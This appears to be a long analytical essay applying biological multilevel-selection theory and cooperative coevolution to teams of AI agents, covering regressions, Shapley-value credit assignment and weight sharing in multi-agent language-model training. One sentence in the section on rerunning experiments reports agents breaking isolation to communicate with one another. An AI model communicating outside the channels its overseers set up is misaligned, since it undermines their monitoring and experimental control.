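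*The genetical theory of multilevel selection* (Gardner, 2015) discusses the biological version of this problem. Members of one animal group often belong to different classes, such as queens and workers or males and females, and their prospects differ for reasons unrelated to their genes. If a gene that gives no advantage happens to be common in the better-off class, it will spread, and a simple covariance will make selection appear to have favoured it.

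Gardner's solution is to calculate the covariance separately for each class and then combine the results, weighting each class by its reproductive value. This is the genetic contribution the class would be expected to make to the distant future if the genes under study had no effect.

The between-group part also now compares the males of one group with the males of other groups, and the females with other females, so selection no longer acts on the group as a whole. In one of Gardner's examples, a wasp lays one male and one female egg in a caterpillar, and the two young compete for food inside it. They are clearly a group, but the brother's success and the sister's belong to separate comparisons. Gardner suggests that the total success of such a mixed group may be meaningless and that scientists might do better to measure something else.

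We could compare each component of the AI team with others of its kind. Suppose the average model leads to half a successor, the average tool gains 80,000 installations, and other teams copy the average prompt 300 times. The team's model then has a relative fitness of 2, its tool 0.5 and its prompt 1. If the model counts for 80% and the other two for 10% each, the team scores 1.75, well above average. If the tool counts for 80% instead, the team scores 0.7.

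Biologists can calculate reproductive values because males and females pass genes to the same future population. A search tool normally isn't an ancestor of any model, and a prompt can outlive the model it was written for, so we can't use shared descent to work out how many installations are worth one successor. Gardner can also give a bull a value for milk yield, a trait it never shows, because it can carry the genes and pass them on to its daughters. A prompt has no weights in which to carry a model's traits, so we can't give it a value for those traits in the same way.

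Even within a single class, the number of copies can be a poor predictor of how many descendants remain in the long run. Gardner gives the example of cancer cells, which multiply quickly but normally leave no descendants once the body dies, and so have no reproductive value. The many copies of a popular model that never gets a successor also have no reproductive value.

Gardner describes three situations in which we can still treat a mixed population's groups as wholes, and each has an AI counterpart. In the simplest, all of a group's members belong to one class, as in a team of only comparable coding agents. We can also treat groups as wholes if all the classes in a group have the same average genes, as they do when its members are clones. A planner, a coder and a tester that all run on the same weights would meet this condition for any trait that comes from the weights, even if the company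 makes many more copies of coders than of planners.

In the remaining situation, every class in a group does equally well compared with others of its kind. This would be true if a company always copied a planner, a coder and a tester together, because each would gain a copy whenever the others did. But if two such teams shared a tester, the tester would gain a copy whenever the company copied either team, while each planner would gain one only when the company copied its own team.

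## Can selection be measured without giving groups a fitness?

Shared members cause difficulties only when we try to give each team a fitness, which isn't always necessary. To find out why a habit is spreading among agents, we can give a fitness only to the agents and treat their teams as part of their circumstances.

### Predicting fitness from two traits

Contextual analysis does this with a regression, a method for finding the numbers that best predict one quantity from others. Heisler and Damuth proposed it for studying selection in 1987. We record each agent's fitness w, its own trait z and the average trait Z of its group, then fit

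w = α + β₁z + β₂Z + e

α is the expected fitness of an agent when its own trait and its group's average are both zero. β₁ is the difference in fitness associated with one more unit of the agent's own trait, among agents whose groups have the same average. β₂ is the difference associated with one more unit of the group's average, among agents whose own traits are the same. e is the part of fitness that the traits don't predict.

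In the first example, with two teams of four, fitness was 2 + 8p − z, where p was the share of helpers in the team. The regression recovers this rule exactly, with β₁ = −1 and β₂ = 8.

Krupp (2024), in *Three Paths Through the Levels of Selection*, shows how to put the regression into the Price equation. If copies are exact and the groups are separate, the result is

w̄ Δz̄ = β₁Var(z) + β₂Var(Z)

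Var(z), the variance of the trait among the agents, is 0.25 in the example, and Var(Z), the variance of their teams' averages, is 0.0625. The individual part is therefore −0.25 and the group part is +0.5. Their sum is +0.25, as before, but the Price equation divided that total differently.

The two methods differ in how they treat the fitness that helpers lose by helping. Team A has more helpers, so this loss lowers its average fitness more than Team B's. The Price equation subtracts that difference from the between-team part, while the regression assigns the whole loss to the individuals. The table shows the results of both methods for the same eight agents under three fitness rules.

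| Fitness rule | Price equation: within teams | Price equation: between teams | Regression: individual part | Regression: group part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 8p − z | −0.1875 | +0.4375 | −0.25 | +0.50 |
| 5 + z | +0.1875 | +0.0625 | +0.25 | 0 |
| 5 + p − z | −0.1875 | 0 | −0.25 | +0.0625 |

The second rule is the earlier example of pseudo-groups, and here the regression correctly gives the group part as zero.

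The regression looks worse under the third rule. Every team averages exactly 5 copies per agent, as if the company gave each team the same number of new copies and left the members to compete for them. Biologists call this soft selection. The regression's group part still isn't zero, and Goodnight (2005), in *Multilevel selection*, concludes that group selection is acting and exactly offsets the effect of individual selection on the groups' averages. Krupp, following Samir Okasha, objects that selection can't favour some groups over others if they all do equally well, and that a fixed supply of resources already explains their equal success. Krupp's explanation is more natural for AI teams, because the equal results would come from a budget rule that somebody chose.

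Krupp also retells Okasha's example of the opposite error. Each organism carries two copies of a gene, which comes in versions A and B. An AA organism leaves 16 gene copies, an AB organism 12 and a BB organism 8. Inside an AB organism, A leaves 8 copies and B leaves 4. Each A therefore leaves 8 copies and each B leaves 4, whatever their partners are, so the group coefficient β₂ is zero. But AB organisms leave fewer copies than AA organisms, and within AB organisms A leaves more than B. These two effects cancel, so the regression gives the same result as it would if partners didn't matter at all.

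### Why overlap doesn't stop the regression

A contextual analysis uses one row of data per agent, even for an agent shared between groups. An agent's fitness is the total number of copies it leaves, wherever the demand for them came from. Groups enter the analysis only as a number that describes each agent's surroundings, and two agents' surroundings can overlap to any extent.

On the lattice, for example, an agent's fitness was 2, plus 2 for each helper among its four neighbours, minus 1 if it helped. If n is the share of helpers among the neighbours, that is w = 2 − z + 8n. Because the neighbourhoods overlap and leave out the agent itself, the second term now needs the covariance of an agent's trait with its neighbours' average:

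w̄ Δz̄ = β₁Var(z) + β₂Cov(n, z)

If the agents are placed at random, the covariance is zero and helping declines. If they are placed in pairs of copies, one neighbour in four always matches, so the covariance is a quarter of Var(z). The total is (8/4 − 1) × Var(z), which is positive, so helping spreads. This agrees with the earlier result without using the cross-shaped groups.

Krupp derives Hamilton's rule from the Price equation in the same way. The covariance divided by the variance is the relatedness r between an agent and its neighbours. Helping spreads if rb is greater than c, where b is the benefit and c is the cost. Here r is ¼, b is 8 and c is 1, so rb is 2 and helping spreads.

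The sign of the individual coefficient, β₁, depends on how we average the trait. In a team of four, averaging over the whole team (p) gives the rule 2 + 8p − z, so β₁ is −1. Averaging over only an agent's three teammates (n) turns the same rule into 2 + z + 6n, so β₁ is +1. Both are correct, because the first compares helpers with their teammates and the second compares them with how they would have done without helping. Anybody who reports an individual coefficient should state which average they used.

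An agent can also have several kinds of surroundings. In the four-by-four grid, running the full test suite helped an agent's row and hurt its column. We can count the testers among its row-mates, r, and among its column-mates, k, and fit

w = α + β₁z + β₂r + β₃k + e

If each tester in the row adds one copy and each tester in the column subtracts half a copy, β₂ is 1 and β₃ is −0.5. We could not have obtained both numbers from a single division into teams.

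The definition of multilevel selection that Goodnight, Schwartz and Stevens published in 1992 leaves room for individuals who belong to several overlapping groups. *Abundant empirical evidence of multilevel selection revealed by a bibliometric review*, by Marín, Clark and colleagues, quotes the definition as variation in individuals' fitness due to their own properties and to "properties of the group or groups of which they are members". The plural may refer only to groups inside larger groups, since Marín and colleagues write of a nested hierarchy, but the regression works whether the groups are nested or overlapping.

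The regression needs enough variation in who works with whom. In the earlier example of five agents in two teams, each team had its own helper and non-helper, and the teams shared a third helper. Half of every helper's teammates are helpers, while all of every non-helper's teammates are. An agent's own trait therefore determines the share of helpers among its teammates, so no regression can separate the two effects. Similarly, if all ten products use the same coding model, the model's effect is the same in every row and becomes part of α. To estimate that effect, we would need some products that use a different model.

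### Jewelweed in the field

In *Multilevel selection in natural populations of Impatiens capensis* (1995), Stevens, Goodnight and Kalisz applied contextual analysis to jewelweed, a wild plant that grows in continuous stands without clear borders between groups. They describe their study as the first to divide selection in a natural population into group and individual parts.

According to Goodnight, they first examined neighbourhoods of increasing size around individual plants to decide how large a plant's surroundings were, and found that plants more than 25 centimetres away had little influence on its fitness. They then counted the plants within that distance and measured many traits, including height, number of leaves and the date the first true leaves appeared. Because these measurements are related, they combined the traits into a few underlying factors, the first of which was roughly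 the plant's size.

The three measures of fitness were survival, the number of open flowers and the number of closed flowers, which pollinate themselves. Larger plants survived better and produced more open flowers, while the size of their neighbours had no significant effect on either. Larger plants also produced more closed flowers, but plants with larger neighbours produced fewer, and the two effects were about equally strong. Goodnight identifies this as soft selection and connects it with a rule familiar to plant ecologists, that a field yields about the same amount over a wide range of planting densities. Krupp wouldn't count this kind of effect as group selection, even though it is the clearest group effect in the study.

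Donohue (2004) thinks biologists should stop asking whether group selection occurs and ask how strong it is compared with individual selection. Its relative strength varies a good deal. Marín and colleagues compared coefficients for size from 19 contextual analyses published between 1995 and 2023, on subjects from water striders and chipmunks to people. Selection at the two levels acted in the same direction in some analyses and in opposite directions in others. The individual effect was stronger in several studies. Marín and colleagues also expect that researchers have published fewer of the analyses in which groups didn't matter.

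Goodnight cautions that the regression measures selection within one generation, and a plant's offspring may not inherit its neighbours. Similarly, if a company copies an agent that did well among helpful teammates and puts the copy on another team, the copy keeps the agent's weights and instructions but loses those teammates.

### Two models built for overlap

A regression describes selection in a population that already exists. Theorists have also built models to predict what selection will do when groups overlap.

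Godfrey-Smith and Kerr's *Selection in ephemeral networks* models networks that last for one round and suggests microbes, marine invertebrates and annual plants as possible applications. The model can produce the two kinds of outcome mentioned earlier, which don't occur when fitness rises linearly with the number of helpers. The pairs of copies on the lattice are enough to show why.

Suppose an agent gains 8 if at least one neighbour helps, and further helpers add nothing. An agent that helps still loses 1. A helper always has its own copy next to it, so it always gets the 8. A non-helper has a non-helping copy next to it, so it gets the 8 only if at least one of its other three neighbours helps. If a share p of the population helps, the probability that none of those three does is (1 − p)³. Helpers therefore average 8(1 − p)³ − 1 more than non-helpers, which is positive when p is below one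 half and negative when it is above. The population settles at half helpers and half non-helpers.

Now suppose an agent gains the 8 only if all four neighbours help. A non-helper never gains it, because its copy is a neighbour that doesn't help, and a helper gains it with probability p³. Helpers are ahead by 8p³ − 1, so helping takes over if more than half the population helps at the start and dies out if less than half does. If each helping neighbour instead adds a benefit of 2, helpers are ahead by 1 whatever p is. Under the all-or-nothing rule, a company that tries out a helpful habit on a few agents could see it fail even though it would have succeeded if more agents had started with it.

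Tarnita and colleagues' model of set-structured populations, also from 2009, allows groups to overlap and persist. Each individual belongs to several sets, such as teams or clubs, and interacts with everyone in them. Two individuals that share three sets interact three times. Newcomers copy a successful individual's strategy and usually its sets too, so membership evolves together with behaviour. *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* (Nowak, Tarnita and Antal, 2010) reviews how population structure affects selection and includes these "games on sets".

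We can work out the condition for cooperation in a single round. In each interaction, a cooperator pays c to give its partner b. Suppose the average cooperator has H interactions with cooperators and J with defectors, and the average defector has K with cooperators. Cooperators earn bH − c(H + J) on average and defectors earn bK, so cooperation spreads if

b(H − K) > c(H + J)

Suppose every agent is on two teams of four and so has six interactions, and half the agents cooperate. If the average agent has four interactions with its own type and two with the other, the condition is 2b > 6c, so the benefit must be more than three times the cost. If teams form at random in a large population, the average agent has three interactions with each type, and no benefit is large enough.

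For the long run, Nathanson, Tarnita and Nowak (2009), in *Calculating Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations*, treat sets as one case of a wider class of models. They assume that selection is weak, so payoffs make only a small difference to fitness, and summarize the whole population structure in a single number, σ. Selection then favours cooperation if

σ(b − c) > b + c

When σ is 1, as in a large population without any structure, this is impossible. When σ is 2, the benefit must again be more than three times the cost. The value of σ depends on how often members change sets. If nobody ever changed, everyone would eventually descend from one individual and share its sets, and there would be no structure left. If everybody changed constantly, copies would scatter and cooperators would meet each other no more than by chance. Cooperation does best somewhere in between. (Anyone who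 wants to calculate σ should take the paper's third equation from the correction that Nathanson and colleagues published in January 2010.)

The formula also requires that all individuals compete equally for reproduction, wherever they interact. A company would meet this condition if it had one budget for new instances, but not if each product had its own.

### A regression with several teams per member

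Contextual analysis works only with traits that somebody has measured. A team may also help its members in ways nobody thought to record, such as by having a patient manager or a tidy code base. Browne, Goldstein and Rasbash (2001), in *Multiple membership multiple classification (MMMC) models*, provide a regression that estimates such effects when members belong to several groups. With the membership weights from the weighted Price equation, where sₖᵢ is the weight of member k in team i, it reads:

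wₖ = β₀ + β₁zₖ + Σᵢ sₖᵢuᵢ + eₖ

The new term is uᵢ, the effect of team i on those who work in it. If an agent has a weight of 0.75 in a team with an effect of +4 and 0.25 in a team with an effect of −2, its teams together add 2.5 to its expected fitness. The model treats the team effects as random draws from a normal distribution with a mean of zero, and the leftovers eₖ as draws from another. Comparing the variances of the two distributions shows how much of the variation in success comes from teams and how much from the agents themselves.

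Browne and colleagues describe an application to an outbreak of salmonella on Danish poultry farms. Each flock lived in one house on one farm, but its chickens came from several parent flocks, each weighted by the share of chickens it supplied. Farms and parent flocks accounted for similar amounts of the variation in infection, and houses on the same farm accounted for less. If the researchers had recorded only one parent flock for each flock, they would probably have underestimated the importance of parentage.

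Leckie warns of this error. Suppose all agents divide their time equally between two randomly chosen teams, and the team effects have a variance of 4. Two agents with one team in common each receive half of that team's effect, so the covariance of their results is ½ × ½ × 4 = 1. An analyst who assigns both agents entirely to the shared team will estimate the variance of the team effects as 1 instead of 4, and will attribute the rest of the teams' influence to differences between the agents. Leckie's teaching material on the same models gives the example of assigning a student to only the first of several teachers, which makes teachers seem less important than they are and students more important. It also distorts the standard errors, which show how precise the estimates are.

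The model can't separate the effects of groups that always occur together. Browne and colleagues give the example of schools where each teacher has one class, so nobody can tell the teacher's effect from the class's. They also require at least as many members as groups, so the method can't be applied to the ten products if we treat the coding model as their only member.

### Group selection, or individuals in different places?

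If a contextual analysis of agents on a lattice finds a large β₂, researchers can agree that agents do better next to helpers and still disagree about whether this is group selection.

Okasha is often read as saying that a kind of group selection occurs wherever the group coefficient makes a difference. Goodnight certainly takes this view. Citing the jewelweed study, he argues that groups "need not be discrete entities" and that selection among separate groups is mathematically no different from selection among overlapping neighbourhoods. In his view, individuals form a group when they interact in ways that affect fitness.

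Godfrey-Smith requires groups that come close to a partition, so he sees only individuals in different surroundings here. A plant with large neighbours is in a worse place, like a plant in poor soil, and nobody would say that selection acts on patches of soil.

Krupp's two examples from Okasha suggest that the coefficient alone can't settle the question. It was positive when the teams all did equally well and zero when the organisms differed. Krupp concludes that we need to know the causes first and recommends diagramming them before choosing a statistical method. On a lattice, that diagram would have arrows from each individual to its neighbours and no separate entry for a group. Godfrey-Smith's description is therefore simpler there, although Goodnight's term does no harm as long as nobody concludes from it that the neighbourhoods compete or leave descendants.

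### Can we find out who affects whom?

Goodnight and Godfrey-Smith both rely on facts about which individuals affect which others. Glymour (2017), in *Cross-Unit Causation and the Identity of Groups*, argues that we can't learn those facts from observational data. Most theories of group selection require groups to be real and define a real group by its members' effects on one another, so we can't test whether a group exists if we can't detect those effects.

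In the grid of sixteen agents, each agent might affect any of the other fifteen, so there are 240 possible effects but only sixteen fitness values from which to estimate them. In nature, each plant lives once, among one set of neighbours, and we never see how it would have done without one of them. Two neighbours may also both do well because they share good soil.

Stevens and colleagues managed with few data per plant by assuming that all plants within 25 centimetres matter in the same way. That gives a good estimate of a neighbour's average effect, but it can't show that one particular plant affects another, and the 25-centimetre radius is itself assumed. The multiple-membership regression has the same limitation, because the analyst supplies the list of teams before running it.

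Glymour sees alternatives to group fitness, but thinks they require or encourage nominalism about groups, the view that groups are only labels we choose for convenience. Many theorists in this debate reject this view. A company might accept it if it only wants to predict which agents will do well. If it wants to know whether two teams are really separate, it has the same problem as the biologists.

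### Swapping agents and running the week again

Much of Glymour's argument need not apply to AI teams, because it concerns observational data and a company can run experiments that a botanist cannot. The company can replace an agent, restore everything else to its earlier state and run the same tasks again.

The company would first save the sixteen agents' memories, the code bases and the remaining budgets. It would run a week's tasks and record how each agent did. Then it would restore the saved state, swap one agent for a standard substitute and repeat the week. Any lasting change in the other fifteen agents' results would be caused by the swap. Because language models normally give somewhat different answers each time, the company would have to run each line-up enough times to average out this variation.

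This could take many runs. Suppose an agent's weekly score varies by about 10 points (one standard deviation) from run to run, and the company wants an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 2 points. If it tests all 240 effects at the usual 5% level and no agent affects any other, it should expect about twelve false alarms. To keep the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, it needs about 1,040 runs of each line-up, or nearly 18,000 runs for the original line-up and sixteen swaps.

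In a better design, each agent has a one-half chance of being replaced in every run, independently of the others. Every run then provides information about all sixteen agents, and about 2,100 runs are enough if the effects are additive. The swaps also give a contextual analysis the variation it needs, including for the five agents whose own trait had determined their teammates' average.

The company can test shared members in the same way. If it replaces the coding model in only one of the ten products and the other nine change, something besides the weights must connect the products, such as a common memory store. Replacing the model in all ten shows how much they depend on the weights.

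Agents that affect each other only in certain combinations are harder to find. If two agents check the same code, replacing either one may change nothing because the other catches the bugs, and the company could wrongly conclude that neither matters. It would have to look at the runs in which both were replaced. Sixteen agents form 120 such pairs, and each pair is replaced together in only a quarter of the runs. The results also depend on the substitute, since an agent that looks valuable compared with a poor substitute may look ordinary compared with a good one.

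The company also cannot rerun everything, because customers remember what happened last week and a model's provider may change the model between runs. Isolation can fail too, as it did when OpenAI's agents communicated with one another in July 2026, and a message from one run to another would spoil the comparison.

The experiment's most serious limit is that it measures scores, while fitness depends on which agents get copied. If managers copy the agents with the highest scores, the company can apply that rule to the results of each run. But if a developer decides once a year whether to train a successor, the company can't repeat that decision a thousand times, and could at best ask what the developer would have done.

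Even a perfect experiment might not find any groups. For the teams {a, m} and {m, b}, it would only confirm the chain of effects we started with, and we would still have no partition. Experiments can answer Glymour's objection, but their results may support Godfrey-Smith's.

### No ranking of teams

We can't rank teams by fitness if we give fitness only to their members. A contextual analysis of the ten products might show that agents leave two more copies for each helpful teammate, and the company could use that to decide which habits to encourage. But the analysis doesn't give any product a fitness, so it can't show which one is the fittest.

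The multiple-membership regression estimates a number uᵢ for each team, which measures how good the team is for the agents that work in it. This is not a ranking of how well the teams themselves do. A team might give its agents easy tasks and plenty of compute, so that they score well and managers make many copies of them for other teams, while its own product loses money and nobody would want a second team like it.

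## How has evolutionary computing credited members that serve in several teams?

Engineers who design software by selection must score each shared member. They start with many versions of a component, copy the good ones with small random changes and delete the rest. Many components do nothing by themselves, so the engineers have to test each one in several complete teams and combine the results into a single number. That number serves as the component's fitness because it determines how many copies the component leaves.

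### Breeding the parts separately

The usual method, cooperative coevolution, keeps a separate population for each part of a design. In *Cooperative Coevolution*, Potter and De Jong describe these populations as cooperating species. They found that on a simple string-matching task, useful parts could emerge through selection for the success of the whole, without anyone designing them.

Suppose one population contains planners and another contains coders. To score a coder, the program pairs it with several planners in turn and gives every pair the same job. A coder paired with five planners belongs to five teams in one generation. Coders compete for copies only with other coders, so nobody has to weigh a coder's value against a planner's.

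The program still has to combine each member's results into one score. If coder X scores 2, 3 and 10 with three planners and coder Y scores 5, 6 and 7, X ranks higher if the program uses the best score, but Y ranks higher if it uses the average or the worst.

In *An Analysis of Cooperative Coevolutionary Algorithms* (2003), Wiegand tested all three rules on 64-bit strings. Two populations each supplied half the bits, and the score depended on whole blocks of bits. In an easy version, each block came from a single population. In a hard version, each block mixed bits from both, so a change that helped with one partner could hurt with another. Wiegand averaged the highest scores from 50 runs of up to 100,000 trials each.

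The rule made no significant difference on the easy version. On the hard version, scoring by the best result did significantly better than the other two rules:

| Partners per component | Best result | Average result | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 465 | 460 | 362 |
| 4 | 596 | 507 | 398 |
| 5 | 538 | 526 | 380 |

The dissertation's figure of 966 for best scoring with three partners looks like a misprint, since the same figure appears in the easy version. In the other rows, scoring by the worst result is clearly a mistake, but scoring by the best result beats scoring by the average only slightly, except with four partners.

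The choice of partners mattered at least as much. In a related test on the hard version, components that worked with one random partner scored 783, while those that worked only with the other population's current champion scored 379. Adding partners helped on the hard version but wasted trials on the easy one, where the score fell from 1,811 with one champion as partner to 1,003 with three. Wiegand concludes that trying more partners is more effective on hard problems than favouring good ones, and notes that this agrees with a 2001 study with Liles and De Jong. A company that tests new tools only with its flagship model may therefore misjudge them.

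Some improvements can't be found by changing one member at a time because they require two members to change at once. Wiegand proves this for a trap problem in which the string of all ones scores highest, but every other string scores lower the more ones it has. In the proof, four or more populations each supply one section of the string, and each keeps a single candidate that it tests with the other populations' current candidates. If two sections still contain zeros, changing either section to all ones lowers the score, so the program rejects the change. The probability of missing the best string approaches 1 as the string gets longer.

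Engineers also have to decide whether to update the populations in turn or all at once. Wiegand shows that the two schedules behave identically when the parts don't interact, and that either can work better when they do. In *Large Scale Empirical Analysis of Cooperative Coevolution* (2011), Luke, Sullivan and Abidi found that updating all at once tended to work better with large populations on moderately complex problems. In *On the Effects of Collaborators Selection and Aggregation in Cooperative Coevolution* (2023), Nadizar and Medvet ran new experiments on how to choose partners and combine their results, so engineers have not settled on a single answer.

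SANE, a system from the 1990s, builds sharing into its design. It evolves a population of neurons, assembles many neural networks from them, and scores each neuron by how well the networks it has served in perform. This is close to Wilson's trait groups, with each network as a temporary group.

Tangled program graphs let a program belong to several teams at once. Only the teams have scores, and the system deletes a program when no team uses it. The system doesn't need to divide a team's success among its programs, but a program that contributes nothing can survive for a long time by belonging to one good team.

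### The climbing game

Scoring by the average can pick the wrong members even when there is no luck involved and every pair gets a trial. The standard example is the climbing game from Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*. Here are its payoffs, with planners and coders as the players:

| | Coder 1 | Coder 2 | Coder 3 | Planner's average |
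|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner 1 | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.3 |
| Planner 2 | −30 | 7 | 6 | −5.7 |
| Planner 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.7 |
| Coder's average | −6.3 | −7.7 | 3.7 | |

The best team is Planner 1 with Coder 1, which scores 11. But Planner 3 has the highest average score among the planners, and Coder 3 has the highest among the coders, so choosing members by their averages produces a team that scores 5. Scoring each member by its worst result selects the same team, while scoring each by its best result selects Planner 1 and Coder 1.

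Wiegand named this failure relative overgeneralization. Planner 3 generalizes well in that it never does badly with any partner, and this raises its average score. *Cooperative Coevolution and Univariate Estimation of Distribution Algorithms* describes the winners as "jacks-of-all-trades", which do reasonably well with the average partner but less well than the right pair would together.

Whether averaging fails depends on how common each partner is. Suppose a share p of the coders are Coder 1 and the rest are divided equally between the other two. Planner 1 then averages 11p − 15(1 − p) and Planner 3 averages 2.5(1 − p), so Planner 1 is ahead only if p is above about 61%. Averaging would keep the best team in place once it was common, but it wouldn't make a rare Planner 1 common. Likewise, the all-or-nothing rule on the lattice kept a helpful habit in place once it was common but didn't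 make a rare one common.

Claus and Boutilier studied learners that repeatedly choose an action and keep a running estimate of what each action earns. The learners usually start with the pair of actions that scores 5. One learner then finds a different action that raises the score to 6, and the other responds with one that raises it to 7. They stop there because any further change by one learner alone lowers the score. No series of changes by one learner at a time, each raising the score, leads from 5 to 11.

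A log of who worked with whom is useful only if the scoring rule uses it. Claus and Boutilier also tested learners that could see what their partner had done and kept a separate estimate for every pair of actions. These learners did only slightly better in a simple coordination game, because they still chose their actions by averaging over what the partner was likely to do.

Learners that aim for the best result also need to consider what their partner is likely to do. In another of the games, two pairs of actions each score 10 points, mixing the two pairs loses 10, and a safe pair scores 2. Learners that judged each action only by its best possible result did badly, because each could aim for a different good pair. In preliminary experiments, learners that also considered how likely the partner was to choose the matching action reached one of the good pairs every time.

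### When a good result is luck

Another weakness of scoring by the best result is that one lucky trial can decide the score. *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games* (Wei and Luke, 2016) tests learners on the climbing game and on two versions with random payoffs. In those versions, Planner 2 and Coder 2 score 14 half the time and 0 otherwise. Their average is still 7, but their best result now beats the 11 or 12 that Planner 1 and Coder 1 can reach.

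The table shows how many of 10,000 runs ended with the pair that is best on average.

| Payoffs | Scoring by average | Scoring by best result | Lenient scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1,661 | 10,000 | 9,999 |
| Random for one pair | 1,820 | 2,821 | 9,930 |
| Random for every pair | 1,763 | 3,874 | 9,016 |

Wei and Luke's lenient learner at first ignores most poor results, because its partner is still learning and may have caused them. It gradually counts more of them, until its scores are close to the average result. By then its partner's behavior has mostly settled, so the average no longer includes many of the partner's poor choices.

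Wei and Luke tuned every method for each game, so weak settings are unlikely to explain the large gaps. But all their games had two players, and both players normally used the same rule. When they paired a lenient learner with one that scored by the best result, the pair succeeded in 9,933 runs with fixed payoffs, but in only 56 runs of one version with random payoffs and 2 of the other. Two companies whose agents share a team could have the same problem if they scored their agents by different rules.

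### What did each member contribute?

All these rules credit a member with the whole result of each team it served in. A member that did nothing in a winning team gets as much credit for that win as one that did all the work. To tell the two apart, we have to ask what the team would have achieved without each of them.

Suppose a team has a coder and two reviewers. The coder finishes 6 tasks a day alone, because bugs take up the rest of its time, and 12 with either reviewer. With both reviewers the team still finishes 12, because they catch the same bugs. The reviewers finish nothing without the coder.

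A member's difference reward is the team's result minus the result the team would have had without that member. It is 12 − 0 = 12 for the coder and 12 − 12 = 0 for each reviewer. A company that dropped every member with a difference reward of zero would lose both reviewers, and its output would fall by half.

The Shapley value, from game theory, avoids this by considering every order in which the members could have joined. In each order, a member gets credit for what it adds when it joins, and its Shapley value is the average of that credit over all the orders.

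| Order of joining | Coder adds | Reviewer A adds | Reviewer B adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder, A, B | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Coder, B, A | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| A, coder, B | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B, coder | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| B, coder, A | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| B, A, coder | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 10 | 1 | 1 |

In general, if v(S) is the result of a set of members S and the team has n members, the Shapley value of member i is

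φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of members in S. The factorial term is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i.

*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) lists three advantages of this method for teams of language models. The credits add up to the team's result, members that contribute equally get equal credit, and a member that never changes the result gets none. Difference rewards don't always add up to the team's result. If a planner and a coder finish 12 tasks together and none apart, each gets a difference reward of 12, for a total of 24.

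Shapley values also suit shared members, because a member's credits from separate teams can be added. Suppose Reviewer A also helps a second coder, who finishes 2 tasks alone and 6 with A. A's Shapley value in that team is (4 + 0)/2 = 2, which brings its total credit across both teams to 3. This works only if neither team's work affects the other's. If A is slower for one team whenever it is busy with the other, we have to treat the two teams as one large team.

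The computation grows quickly with team size, because a full calculation requires the result of every possible set of members. A team of three has 8 sets, counting the empty one, and the 31 members of the ten products have over two billion. Anyone using the method on a large team has to estimate the values from a sample.

A member's credit also doesn't measure what another copy would add. The coder earned credit for 10 of the 12 tasks, but a second coder might finish 10 more or just get in the way. If Reviewer B left, Reviewer A's Shapley value would rise from 1 to 3 even though A did nothing new. Shapley values also don't help with a developer's yes-or-no decision about a successor, since ten products with equal revenue would each get a tenth share, just as they did with equal weights.

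### Credit in teams of language models

Credit assignment has come back into use with teams of language models, mainly for training. In reinforcement learning, a program changes a model's weights so that outputs followed by a high reward become more likely. If a planner writes a good plan and the coder then carries it out badly, a low reward given to the whole team will make the good plan less likely next time.

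Researchers had already used Shapley values to train teams of other kinds of agents. *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) traces this work back to a 2020 algorithm called SQDDPG. The main practical difficulty is that a program has to learn values for so many possible sets of members that training becomes unstable. The framework trains a model to satisfy the basic properties that define Shapley values instead of calculating them from the formula.

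*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) introduces SHARP, which trains language-model teams with rewards derived from Shapley values. According to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, SHARP estimates Shapley values from samples and improved average results by 23.7% over single-agent systems and 14.1% over other multi-agent systems. The second figure better indicates how much the Shapley-based rewards help, since the first also includes any benefit from using a team.

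The same survey describes several alternatives. M-GRPO works out each agent's contribution by comparing results across different line-ups, then compares each agent's own attempts with one another. In LLM-MCA, another language model reads the team's whole conversation and assesses each agent's contribution. QLLM has a language model write a short program that computes the credits. Judging from a transcript takes much less computation than running thousands of extra trials, but it doesn't show how the team would have done without a member. The model doing the judging might also give too much credit to an agent that describes its own work well.

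*Shapley-Coop* (2025) uses Shapley values differently, as payments between agents that each pursue their own reward. An agent that gives up some of its own reward to help others may then gain overall. Agents often can't predict the long-term value of their help, so the method has them negotiate and estimate one another's contributions.

### One model for every role, or one for each?

Developers who train a team must decide whether its members should share weights. In most teams of language models, one model plays every role and only the prompts differ. *Stronger-MAS* (2025) notes this of AutoGen and MetaGPT, two widely used frameworks.

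Roles that share weights still need credit assignment. *UnityMAS-O* (2026), a training system that lets developers share all, some or none of the weights between roles, can calculate a separate reward for each role even when they all use one model. All the roles get the same new weights, so the rewards determine which behaviour the model learns for each role.

Experiments have given conflicting results on whether one shared model works better than a separate model for each role. *IterSynth* (2026) tested both arrangements in a search system with two roles, a planner and a synthesizer that combines what the system finds. A single model with 8 billion weights that filled both roles did better than two models of that size, each trained for one role. The paper attributes this to skills that both roles need, such as judging which evidence is relevant. But the single model also learned from both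 roles' examples, while each separate model saw only its own, so the extra training data could explain part of the result.

*Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) reports the opposite outcome for a searcher and a generator, which writes the answer. Both roles ran on one model of the same size, and training changed only a small set of added weights, called an adapter. A shared adapter performed slightly better early in training, but separate adapters overtook it and kept extending their lead, probably because the roles first learned things they had in common and later needed to specialize.

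Separate adapters also outperformed a shared one in *Multi²* (2026), which trained a hierarchy of agents on text-based tasks. Replacing them with a shared adapter significantly lowered results on both familiar and new kinds of tasks in ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments. Tests on two other sets of tasks also supported separate adapters.

These arrangements are hard to compare fairly. *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (2026) explains that whether roles share an adapter also affects how a program divides its training steps among them. A role could therefore improve after a split because it gets more training rather than because it has its own weights.

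Three experiments on different tasks tentatively suggest that sharing weights helps most when roles need similar skills or training is short, and that separate weights help when roles differ and training is long. Adapters make it harder to say whether a model is one member or many, because two agents can share nearly all their weights while each has a small part that can be trained separately.

### When nobody chooses the scoring rule

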